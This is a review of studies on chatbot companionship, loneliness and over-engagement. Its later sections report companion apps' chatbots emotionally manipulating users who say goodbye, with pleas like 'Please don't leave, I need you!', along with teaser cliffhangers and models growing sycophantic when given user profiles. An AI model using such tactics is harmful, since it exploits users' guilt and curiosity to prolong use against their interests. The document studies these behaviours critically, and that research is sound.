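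Akbulut and colleagues mainly studied personalisation. One group's chatbot received summaries of previous conversations, and another group's received a profile based on a long survey that participants had filled in beforehand. A third group's chatbot had no information about them. Average closeness was almost identical in the three groups, at 4.18, 4.22 and 4.16. Closeness rose over the five days in all three, and no faster with either kind of personalisation.

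The exceptions mostly concerned advice and disclosure:

- **Taking advice.** After the first conversation, both personalised groups were *less* inclined to act on the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can seem presumptuous if it appears to know someone too soon. However, the memory version had nothing to remember yet, so the instruction to personalise may have changed the advice itself.
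- **Sharing information.** The amount of personal information in people's messages grew faster with memory. They didn't report that these conversations were any more intimate, so they may not have noticed that they were disclosing more.
- **Asking other people.** The group with the survey profile was the one that did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. The researchers' explanation is that a chatbot working from a file seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person. They didn't test this.

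Kirk and colleagues' null results are more informative than Akbulut and colleagues', because about 1,000 people used a chatbot with memory and about 1,000 used one without, over four weeks. Akbulut and colleagues had about 330 people per group and designed their study to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed smaller ones. Their chatbot also had only four earlier conversations to draw on by the fifth day.

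The effects may be weak partly because people can feel known without being remembered. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants whose chatbot had no memory still rated how much it remembered 13.2 points higher if it was warm. Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots also started each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, yet people felt increasingly understood by two of the three versions. The effects may also be weak because memory mostly repeats what the user has already told the chatbot.

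These results don't show that memory is harmless in general. The trials lasted four weeks and five days, and both added only short summaries to a chatbot's instructions. A commercial assistant may draw on years of conversations, emails and calendar entries. Memory could also affect users indirectly. Some models became far more sycophantic when Jain and colleagues gave them a profile of the user, and that sycophancy might change how people relate to a chatbot even if being remembered doesn't.

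### Do people come to prefer the chatbot?

Repeated conversations might also change whom people turn to for emotional support. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many people never set out to get it from a chatbot. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions that a colleague has upset them, and gets a kind reply. They then see chatbots as a better source of comfort and are more likely to go to one next time. The researchers call this *path dependence* because earlier choices steer later ones and make it harder to switch back.

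Their most direct evidence comes from the MIT and OpenAI trial. Participants said at the start and end of the 28 days whether they would prefer to talk to a person or an AI about personal issues.

| Kind of conversation | Preference for AI | Preference for people |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | +11.6% | −10.3% |
| Open-ended | +9.5% | −5.4% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

This is better evidence than the result about heavy users, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of conversation. It doesn't contradict the revised abstract, since a person can prefer a chatbot for some conversations without being distressed when it is unavailable. But the participants who had personal conversations had spent a month doing what the question was about, at the researchers' request, so some of them may just have come to see it as normal.

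Perhaps only people who already like chatbots respond this way. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. People recalled a recent emotional event and said whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their preference. The analysis covered 944 people who shared an experience, 529 of them with an AI (GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other).

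Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a person's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in the future, even if they had originally wanted a person. This suggests that a chatbot's support can change people's preferences even if they didn't seek it out or especially admire it.

However, the human partner was a stranger who had been told to be supportive and empathetic. Neither the stranger nor the chatbot had much reason to mention a problem of their own or ask for anything, so the experiments compared two listeners. They don't show how a chatbot compares with a friend who knows the person and sometimes needs support too.

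People can come to prefer talking to a chatbot without any path dependence, just as somebody who starts going to a new café can still return to the old one. Path dependence would require talking to a chatbot to make talking to people harder or less appealing. Ibrahim and colleagues found some evidence of this in an experiment with 592 people. Compared with people who had used a neutral chatbot, those who had just discussed a problem with a sycophantic one expected to need slightly more effort to be understood by a friend, relative or partner, and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough.

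The three-week trial is less clear. People normally prefer to get personal advice from friends and family, and this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among people who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted, whereas a self-reinforcing process should make it grow. The comparison was also only between chatbots, because the group without one didn't answer the weekly questions. People with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one, but spent no less time with others.

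A single conversation may not have lasting effects. In Kirk and colleagues' single-session study, neither the chatbot's warmth nor the topic made a significant difference to people's interest in AI companionship a month later. In the four-week trial, both did. Repetition therefore seems to matter, although the comparison wasn't randomised.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not match behaviour. Someone who says on day 28 that they would rather confide in an AI might still ring their sister after a bad day.

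## Do people end up less lonely or more lonely?

People usually feel less lonely straight after talking to a friendly chatbot. In longer trials, though, they haven't ended up less lonely, and in the largest one, a month of daily personal conversations left them lonelier.

Researchers define loneliness as the unpleasant gap between the company people have and the company they want, so someone with a busy social life can be lonelier than someone who lives alone. Several of the studies below use a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. On its three-item short form, people rate how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. In one common scoring, "hardly ever" counts as 1, "some of the time" as 2 and "often" as 3, so totals range from 3 to 9. A woman who often lacks companionship, sometimes feels left out and hardly ever feels isolated would score 6.

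### Fifteen minutes of relief

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments that found a benefit. In one, the researchers assigned people recruited online to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to a chatbot that posed as a person. Before and after, participants rated how lonely they felt at that moment on a 100-point scale.

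| How people spent the 15 minutes | Number of people | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness by 6.8 points and talking to a person reduced it by 7.1, while the small drop from watching YouTube was not statistically significant. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that a chatbot helps about as much as a person does, but the groups were too small to establish that. By rough arithmetic, the true difference between chatbot and person could be 6 or 7 points in either direction, about as large as the reductions themselves. As in Shi and colleagues' experiments, the person was a stranger rather than a friend.

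In a longer experiment, 314 people completed a week of daily 15-minute chats with a chatbot built on GPT-4, while 362 others only answered the loneliness questions. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each chat, but the relief seems to have worn off by the next day. People began their chats at an average of 36.6 points, while the group without a chatbot scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups. De Freitas and colleagues suggest this may be because participants found the daily check-ins caring.

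A third experiment tested whether the chatbot's manner mattered. In it, 1,381 people each talked for 15 minutes to one of three versions of GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant. It didn't change significantly with a chatbot that would only do grammar, sums and unit conversions. People felt far more heard by the companion (71 points out of 100) than by the assistant (25), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the companion's advantage. But participants gave both ratings after the same chat, so those who simply enjoyed it might have answered more positively on both.

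### A stranger, a chatbot or a journal

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) tested whether daily relief from loneliness accumulates. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students at a Canadian university texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot named Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Li and colleagues designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in, as an ideal supportive friend would. The students completed the UCLA loneliness scale before the study and again on the fifteenth day.

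Only those who had texted another student became less lonely by the end of the fortnight. The chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, although it improved students' mood. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that negative moods eased right after texting with Sam, much as they did after texting with a person.

Students who had texted a peer were also the most likely to carry on after the study ended, followed by those who had texted Sam and then those who had kept the journal.

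In a 21-day trial, Guingrich and Graziano assigned participants either to chat with a companion chatbot every day or to play word games. The trial found no significant effect on social health, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the 183 participants' loneliness didn't differ overall between the two groups either. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion.

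### Do people need to give support as well as receive it?

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that Sam, the chatbot in Li's study, expressed more empathy than the human partners did but eased loneliness less. If receiving empathy were what made people less lonely, the students who texted with Sam should have benefited most.

However, students were more likely to respond in kind to a person, and Li thinks this explains the result. With a chatbot, she says, "you never have the chance to give something back". On this hypothesis, people become less lonely partly by caring for someone else, because it makes them feel that they matter. A partner like Sam, which could offer support but had no troubles of its own, would then help less than one who sometimes needs support, even if both were equally kind.

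This is a plausible explanation, and it fits the idea that conversations build closeness when both people disclose something. But Li's study only suggests it, because the two kinds of partner differed in much more than whether they needed support:

- **A new acquaintance.** The student pairs met in person at the start of the study, according to a summary by Metko. Each student in a pair therefore gained somebody they might run into on campus. A lonely first-year who now knows one more person has a good reason to report less isolation, whoever comforted whom.
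- **Shared circumstances.** A fellow student can mention that he hasn't made any friends yet either. Hearing that other people are struggling may be a relief even to someone who offers him nothing in return.
- **Being known.** The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley has a different explanation for why chatbots don't create connection. He told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, that a chatbot can't provide the sense of being known by another person. A peer could provide it just by listening.

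Feeling connected could also have led the students to reply more warmly to people, rather than the other way around. People tend to be more considerate to someone they have started to like.

De Freitas and colleagues' first experiment is weak evidence against the hypothesis. Talking to a stranger, who could have needed support, brought no detectable extra relief compared with talking to a chatbot, which didn't need any. But fifteen minutes may be too short for people to feel that they have helped, so the benefits of giving support may only appear over days or weeks.

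To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to vary how much people give while keeping the partner human. They could pair students at random with partners, half of whom are asked to share their own troubles and half only to listen. If the students whose partners shared troubles became less lonely than the others, and both groups received the same amount of empathy, giving would be a much more likely explanation. Researchers would still need to rule out the possibility that students were comforted by hearing that somebody else has the same problem.

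### A month of personal conversations

The largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), found harm. It involved 12,365 people, about forty times as many as Li's. The researchers randomly assigned French adults either to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days or to carry on as usual.

The people asked to talk to an AI became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives. They ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov reports that they also spent less time in person with friends and family, although they rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the control group did.

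Fréget and colleagues hadn't assumed that this would happen. Their pre-analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, dated 3 January 2026, sets out two pairs of opposing predictions:

| Question | If AI helps | If AI harms |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to people's feelings? | Talking gives them structure, support and feedback, so they feel better | Talking makes them dwell on their problems, so they feel worse |
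| What happens to their social lives? | They cope better and see more of other people | The AI becomes a convenient substitute, so they see less of other people |

The results match the predictions in the last column. The researchers named their outcomes in advance, so they couldn't pick out whichever ones looked bad. They also committed to correcting for the number of outcomes tested, because a trial that measures a dozen things will often find an effect on one of them by chance.

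A trial this large can detect effects too small for most people to notice. According to the plan, 8,000 people completing both surveys would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. A statistically significant increase in loneliness therefore doesn't mean the typical participant became much lonelier.

The main planned analysis compares everyone assigned to talk to an AI with everyone assigned to carry on as usual, whether or not they did as they were asked. This keeps the groups comparable, but it dilutes the effect of the conversations. If only half of the first group had talked to an AI, and the request had not affected the other half, the effect on those who did would be twice the reported average. The instruction did substantially raise personal use of AI, but participants counted their own days of conversation, and the researchers never saw the conversations.

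Dropout could distort the result in either direction. If people in the AI group with busy social lives got tired of the daily task and skipped the final survey, the rest of the group would look lonelier even if the AI had no effect. The plan assumed that a fifth of participants would drop out. It included a check that trims the group with more completed surveys, to see whether the result holds under unfavourable assumptions about who is missing. In a pilot with 1,000 people, dropout didn't differ between the groups.

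Even if the effect is real, the AI may not be responsible for all of it. The participants had to discuss their experiences, feelings, goals and concerns every day for four weeks, and the control group had no similar task. Someone who spends ten minutes every evening going over a quarrel may feel worse whether they type it to a chatbot or write it in a notebook. Li's study had a journal group, and the chatbot group did no worse. But the journal group wrote one sentence a day, which leaves little room for brooding, so the two tasks weren't equivalent.

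Another explanation, which Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov, is that an AI conversation may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave a person less inclined to go out or call somebody. This would connect loneliness to sycophancy. If the chatbot agrees that the brother behaved badly, the man has less reason to ring him. The plan was to ask participants whether the AI seemed biased towards their side in conflicts, because Fréget and colleagues expected substitution to be more likely among those who thought it was.

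### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from another device.

Of these people, 84.4% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than giving it up for a day. The effect is small: if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had gone two weeks without AI would be less lonely about 53% of the time.

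People in the two-week group also reported more in-person interactions (by 0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (by 0.10) than people in the one-day group. The difference in daily interactions grew over the two weeks. The groups didn't differ significantly in time spent working, mood or general well-being.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small requests for help to other people. Some participants said that without it, they had asked relatives for recipes or thought up ideas with colleagues. Even a question about a stew gives a relative a chance to help, and it may lead to news about her hip operation. If this explanation is right, a chatbot can reduce reciprocal conversation even if nobody confides in it.

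The participants' own accounts support this only in part. When they described how their social lives had changed, 41.5% mentioned improvements, but 42.3% reported little or no change, and only 7.7% explicitly said they had turned to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI. The others may not have noticed such small changes, or something else may have reduced their loneliness. For example, 9.2% credited having more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices.

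Everyone knew which group they were in, so people who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more connected, or made a point of seeing friends. They received an $80 bonus for finishing, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group, but if the money had made them rate everything more favourably, their mood should have improved too. A more serious problem is that 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for this, but they could not adjust for differences they hadn't measured.

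Two weeks after the fortnight ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey. Participants who had gone longer without AI said they were still using it less. However, among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in number of messages or time spent. The benefit may have lasted because people kept up their new social habits, but that is hard to confirm because about three in ten participants are missing.

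### Are companion users lonelier to begin with?

In surveys, people who use chatbots for company tend to report lower well-being. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. About 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, and this group's well-being was about half a standard deviation (0.48) lower than other users'.

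Overall, people who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher well-being. But among those who used it for companionship, more intensive use and more self-disclosure were both associated with lower well-being. Between people, by contrast, disclosure usually goes with closeness.

People may turn to chatbots for company because they are already unhappy. Participants with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to use the chatbot for companionship and told it more about themselves. The well-being measure makes this harder to rule out, because three of its six items cover loneliness, social support and belonging. People who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely or lack support or belonging will score low before they start using it.

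Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* overstates the survey's findings when it says that people with limited social networks felt more lonely *after* seeking support from chatbots. The survey measured everyone only once, so it can't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

A year later, the same research group followed up users from the survey. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, report that 439 of 1,182 people returned, of whom 108 had stopped using chatbots. How much people had used Character.AI at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later, once the researchers took account of their earlier well-being and current use. They did find an indirect link:

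1. People who used the chatbot more intensively at the start tended to do so a year later as well.
2. People who used it more intensively a year later spent less time with others in person.
3. People who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

This fits the idea that chatbots displace human company, but the estimated effects are very small. Someone who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensely at the start would, through continued use, have well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Steps 2 and 3 also compare answers from the same survey, so low well-being could have led people to withdraw from others and use a chatbot more.

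The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a study in which Folk and Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries four times in a year about their chatbot use and loneliness. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, loneliness predicted that people would later seek companionship from chatbots, and doing so predicted more loneliness later.

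Researchers can use repeated surveys to compare these two directions. If people who are lonelier in March use chatbots more in June, loneliness may lead to use. The reverse may be true if people who use chatbots more in March are lonelier in June. Both can be true at once, and then a lonely person could get caught in a loop. But as with heavy use in Fang and colleagues' trial, a life change such as a separation could explain both the use and the loneliness. Folk and Dunn's study was exploratory, so it is better at suggesting such a loop than at confirming one.

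Larger surveys find the same association but do not show whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or results from it. *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 3,300 people in Germany. Those who regularly had personal conversations with AI tended to be lonelier and more isolated, particularly men and young people. In France, the research institute CRÉDOC (2026) found that 23% of people under 40 had used AI for psychological support, friendship or love, and that such use was linked to distress and loneliness.

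### Why do the studies disagree?

The table brings the main studies together. "SD" stands for standard deviations.

| Study | Design | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | Randomised trial, 54 people with a chatbot | 15 minutes | 46 people who talked to a person | Loneliness fell by 6.8 points out of 100 with the chatbot and 7.1 with the person |
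| De Freitas and colleagues, daily sessions | Randomised trial, 676 people who finished | 7 days | Only answering questions | Loneliness fell by 5.9 points during each chat, but the relief didn't build up |
| Li | Randomised trial, 296 students | 2 weeks | A peer or a journal | Loneliness fell only with a peer |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Randomised trial, 183 people | 21 days | Word games | No overall effect on loneliness |
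| Fréget and colleagues | Randomised trial, 12,365 French adults | 28 days | Usual behaviour | More loneliness, depressive affect and dinners alone |
| Zhao and colleagues | Randomised trial, 625 ChatGPT users | 2 weeks without AI | One day without AI | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower without AI |
| Zhang and colleagues, first survey | One survey, 1,131 Character.AI users | None | Users with other main purposes | Well-being about 0.48 SD lower among those seeking companionship |
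| Zhang and colleagues, follow-up | Two surveys, 439 people | About 12 months | More and less intensive users | No direct link with later well-being; indirect links of 0.02 to 0.03 SD |
| Folk and Dunn | Four surveys, about 2,000 adults | 12 months | More and less lonely people, and heavier and lighter users | Loneliness and companionship use each predicted the other |

**Time scale** explains the sharpest contrast. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt just before and after a chat. The longer trials asked about loneliness after weeks of use, when any relief from a single conversation had probably faded. Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack", a fair description of something that eases loneliness for an hour. That relief still has some value, and a person who is miserable at midnight may have no better option.

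**The comparison group** also matters a great deal. A chatbot looks good compared with 15 minutes of doing nothing, which made people lonelier, but in ordinary life people might have spent those 15 minutes on the phone with a friend. The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues couldn't measure whether chatbots displace time with friends, because all participants had a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues' finding that warmth made no difference to psychosocial health is therefore compatible with the French result, since warm and cold chatbots might take people away from their friends to the same extent.

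Li's null result doesn't contradict the French trial either. With about 100 students per group, her study would usually have missed an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. But her result makes a large benefit unlikely for students like these.

**The type of chatbot** seems to matter more for immediate relief than for lasting loneliness. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the caring companion brought four times as much relief as the formal assistant. But Sam was caring too, and the students who texted it ended up no less lonely than those who kept a journal. People in the French trial used whatever tool they liked, so the trial can't show whether a companion chatbot would have done better than a general-purpose one.

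The participants also differed. Fréget and colleagues recruited from a general panel, so many of the people they asked to confide in an AI may not have wanted to. Shi and colleagues found that only people who had chosen an AI rated its support as better than a person's, and an unwanted daily conversation could well leave someone feeling worse. The French trial shows the effect of asking people in general to talk to an AI about personal matters, but it is less informative about people who choose to do so.

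Zhao and colleagues' participants had chosen to use ChatGPT, and they became less lonely without it. The other trial added AI conversations instead of removing them, in a different country and with a different kind of use, and its results were consistent with this. Together, the trials are the best evidence that regular use can make people slightly lonelier. However, participants in both trials knew which group they were in, and they reported their own feelings and how often they saw others.

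### Might isolated older people benefit?

The case for chatbots may be strongest for people who have little company to lose. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on Li's study, told UBC that students have many opportunities to meet people and that AI companions could be valuable for more isolated groups, such as elderly adults. A first-year student who texts a chatbot instead of going to the common room misses a chance to be with other people, but a housebound man of 86 who talks to one between his carer's visits may not.

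The evidence that chatbots make people less lonely is thin. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness. But in a study by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness also declined among participants who had no chatbot and only answered questions every day. A before-and-after improvement can't show how much the chatbot contributed. People may also join such a programme when they are loneliest and then recover somewhat anyway.

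Older technologies have a mixed record. De Freitas and colleagues cite reviews in which robot pets and some other technological aids did not significantly reduce loneliness, and more promising studies of older adults. They also mention an earlier chatbot study of older patients with serious mental illness during the pandemic, but its chatbot mostly followed fixed rules. A modern language model can hold a much more varied conversation, so poor results with robot pets or scripted chatbots wouldn't rule out better ones now.

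None of the randomised trials in the table specifically recruited isolated older people. The French plan compares age groups, but the oldest group is everyone aged 55 and over, so it combines people who are still working with people in their nineties. It separately compares people who were more and less lonely at the start. To learn about isolated older people, researchers would need to look at those who are both old and lonely, and preferably at how often they have visitors.

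A chatbot could also displace human company. If a daughter knows her father has a chatbot to talk to, she may ring him less often, and he would lose conversations with her without having chosen the chatbot over her. And if Li is right that people need to give support, a chatbot would meet only part of his need. He may have plenty of people looking after him but nobody who asks for his help. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger, whom Osmonbekov quotes, says that talking to a chatbot won't replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing".

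## Why do people keep talking longer than they meant to?

*Over-engagement* means talking to a chatbot longer or more often than a person intended or benefits from. Some product features make a conversation easier to start or more awkward to end. Researchers have measured the effects of a few of these features, and most of those effects are small for any one person.

### Constant availability

A chatbot is available at any hour. Conversations between friends often end because one of them is tired or has to get up for work, but a chatbot's user has to decide alone when to stop. Harvard D3 describes a study of 14 Replika users who had made the app part of their routines, at lunch or before bed, and possibly talked to it for hours. A study this small can't show how much of that time was due to constant access, but an experiment could, for instance by closing the app at midnight for a random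 half of its users.

### Replies that end in a question or an offer

A question or offer at the end of a chatbot's reply invites another message. Many offers are useful, such as an offer to turn a recipe into a shopping list. A *teaser* is different because it holds back something the user might want to know. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes examples that ChatGPT users shared on Reddit in March 2026. One reply about a shaggy haircut ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake" that stylists make, without saying what it was. Later that month, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing", according to TechRound's *ChatGPT Has Been Flattering You And It Could Be Costing Your Business*.

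*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a post from the same month, tried to find the cause. It collected 864 replies from eight OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to general questions, with no *system prompt* (the operator's standing instructions). None contained a teaser, and neither did 450 replies from GPT-5 models to "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website. Ordinary offers of further help were common in some models, appearing in 71% of GPT-5.4 mini's replies but only 6% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

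The author concludes that the teasers probably came from a change to ChatGPT's system prompt. That would explain why they seemed to appear in several models at once and disappear just as suddenly, but the author didn't test the website's actual instructions. Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't show what OpenAI wanted, since asking a model to suggest useful next steps could also produce cliffhangers.

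*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models for *engagement hooks*, defined as tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Hooks are one of nine kinds of behaviour it checks for in replies to 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real conversations. Across all nine kinds, Grok 4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%. The three most common failures among the 26 models tested were not making clear that the model is an AI, presenting itself as a replacement for human company, and flattery. Hooks were not in the top three.

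The researchers selected messages that had made older models misbehave, so these rates don't show how often people meet such behaviour in everyday use.

### Messages the chatbot sends first

A chatbot can also start the conversation, most mildly by showing a list of suggested questions when someone opens the app. *ICEBREAKER for Conversational Agents* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ByteDance built because about 20% of users opened its chatbot and left without typing anything. The system reads summaries of a person's earlier conversations, picks out interests the person seems likely to return to, and writes a few questions about them. It favours questions that it predicts the person will click and that should lead to more sessions.

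ByteDance tested the system on its users for more than a month. Compared with the version already in use, it increased clicks on the suggestions by 9.4% and the number of days people used the chatbot by 0.18%. (The abstract gives figures ten times as large, because it has per cent signs where the results table has per mille.) For someone who used the chatbot on 200 days a year, that would be less than half a day more. Across hundreds of millions of users, it adds up to a lot of extra use. The paper doesn't report whether people were glad to have started those conversations.

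Huang and colleagues' benchmark scores only replies, so it also can't check for excessive notifications that arrive when the app is closed, even though their rules for chatbots cover excessive notifications.

### Pleas when the user tries to leave

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do when someone says goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three collections. The share rose above half in some of the longest conversations. The most absorbed users therefore seem the most likely to say goodbye.

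The researchers then tested six popular apps, with 200 conversations in each. GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and then sent a prepared farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". These farewells were simulated, though the abstract calls them "real farewells". Two of the researchers read the chatbot's reply to each farewell and judged whether it was emotionally manipulative.

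"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" classified 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to users' goodbyes as manipulative, along with 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for these five apps. It excludes a sixth, the well-being app Flourish, which produced no manipulative replies. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%.

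To test whether such replies keep people talking, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. The table shows how common each tactic was in the apps and how long people stayed in the experiment.

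| Tactic | Words used in the experiment | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time people stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral goodbye) | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds |
| Hinting at something they would miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Holding them back | "Grabs you by the arm" | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Pressing for an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds |
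| Objecting that it is too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Claiming to need them | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Ignoring the farewell | Not tested | 3% | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics. The most common tactic, objecting that the user was leaving too soon, appeared in about 13% of all replies from the five apps.

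Every tactic kept people talking longer than the neutral goodbye did. According to the abstract, manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times, but this refers to the number of messages, which rose from an average of 0.23 to 3.60. The extra time was short, at most about 80 seconds.

The participants also said goodbye because the study told them to, so they had no pressing reason to leave, and some may have thought that answering the chatbot was part of the task. People who really want to leave might ignore its plea to stay. But a user who hears such a plea every night might lose more time than a single test can show.

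### Did they stay because they were enjoying it?

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how curious, angry or guilty they had felt after the chatbot's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed after the chatbot hinted at "one more thing". Angrier participants sent more messages but didn't stay longer, which suggests that annoyed people told the chatbot off and left. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained the extra engagement.

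A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives better evidence because it compares feelings between randomly assigned groups. After a 15-minute conversation, curiosity was 68 points out of 100 with the hint and 52 without it, while expected enjoyment was almost the same (57 and 58). The results were similar after a five-minute conversation, so the tactic seems to work without a bond.

Politeness may be another reason, as many people answered a chatbot's plea the way they would answer a person's. The researchers read 250 conversations from the first experiment in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person said again that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One participant, whose chatbot had described grabbing them by the arm, offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

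In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the chatbot grabbed the user's arm, 70 after it said it needed them, and 43 after it hinted at "one more thing". The last score was not significantly different from the score for the neutral goodbye. The tactic that kept people talking longest was among the least likely to make them want to quit, although these were people's predictions about an imaginary app.

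### Who profits from a longer conversation?

What a company gains from an extra hour of conversation depends on how it charges:

- **Advertising.** A longer conversation gives the company more opportunities to show adverts.
- **Pay-per-use.** If users buy credits for messages, every extra message brings in money.
- **Subscriptions.** With a flat monthly fee, an extra hour brings in nothing and uses computing power. The ideal customer renews every month and doesn't talk much. But the company still has a reason to encourage a habit, because people tend to cancel subscriptions they don't use.

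Many companies earn money from both subscriptions and adverts. OpenAI has long sold ChatGPT subscriptions, and it added adverts to the Free and Go plans in February 2026, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026).

Advertising doesn't neatly predict how often companion apps send manipulative replies. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried adverts at the time of the farewell study. The first two had the highest rates of manipulative replies, but Chai had the lowest of the five apps that produced any. Flourish produced no manipulative replies and was the only app with neither adverts nor premium extras. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of the business model from that of their other differences.

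A financial incentive also doesn't prove intent. Users created many of the characters on Character.AI, so a possessive character may reflect what its creator wanted. A language model could also have learned from romantic fiction that lovers beg each other to stay. De Freitas and colleagues say it is still unclear how the pleas arise and whether the apps' designers know how common they are.

Companies' own documents are better evidence of what they want. Zheng and colleagues state that ByteDance's suggested questions should "maximize subsequent engagement". OpenAI said it wanted ChatGPT to help users solve problems instead of maximising engagement, and planned reminders to take breaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it doesn't want ChatGPT to become a social media time sink*. After withdrawing an overly flattering update in 2025, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would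 give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The teasers of March 2026 show that ChatGPT could still behave in ways that prolonged conversations. OpenAI removed them quickly, as one would expect if it meant what it said, but the public complaints alone may have prompted it to.

### When the chatbot changes or disappears

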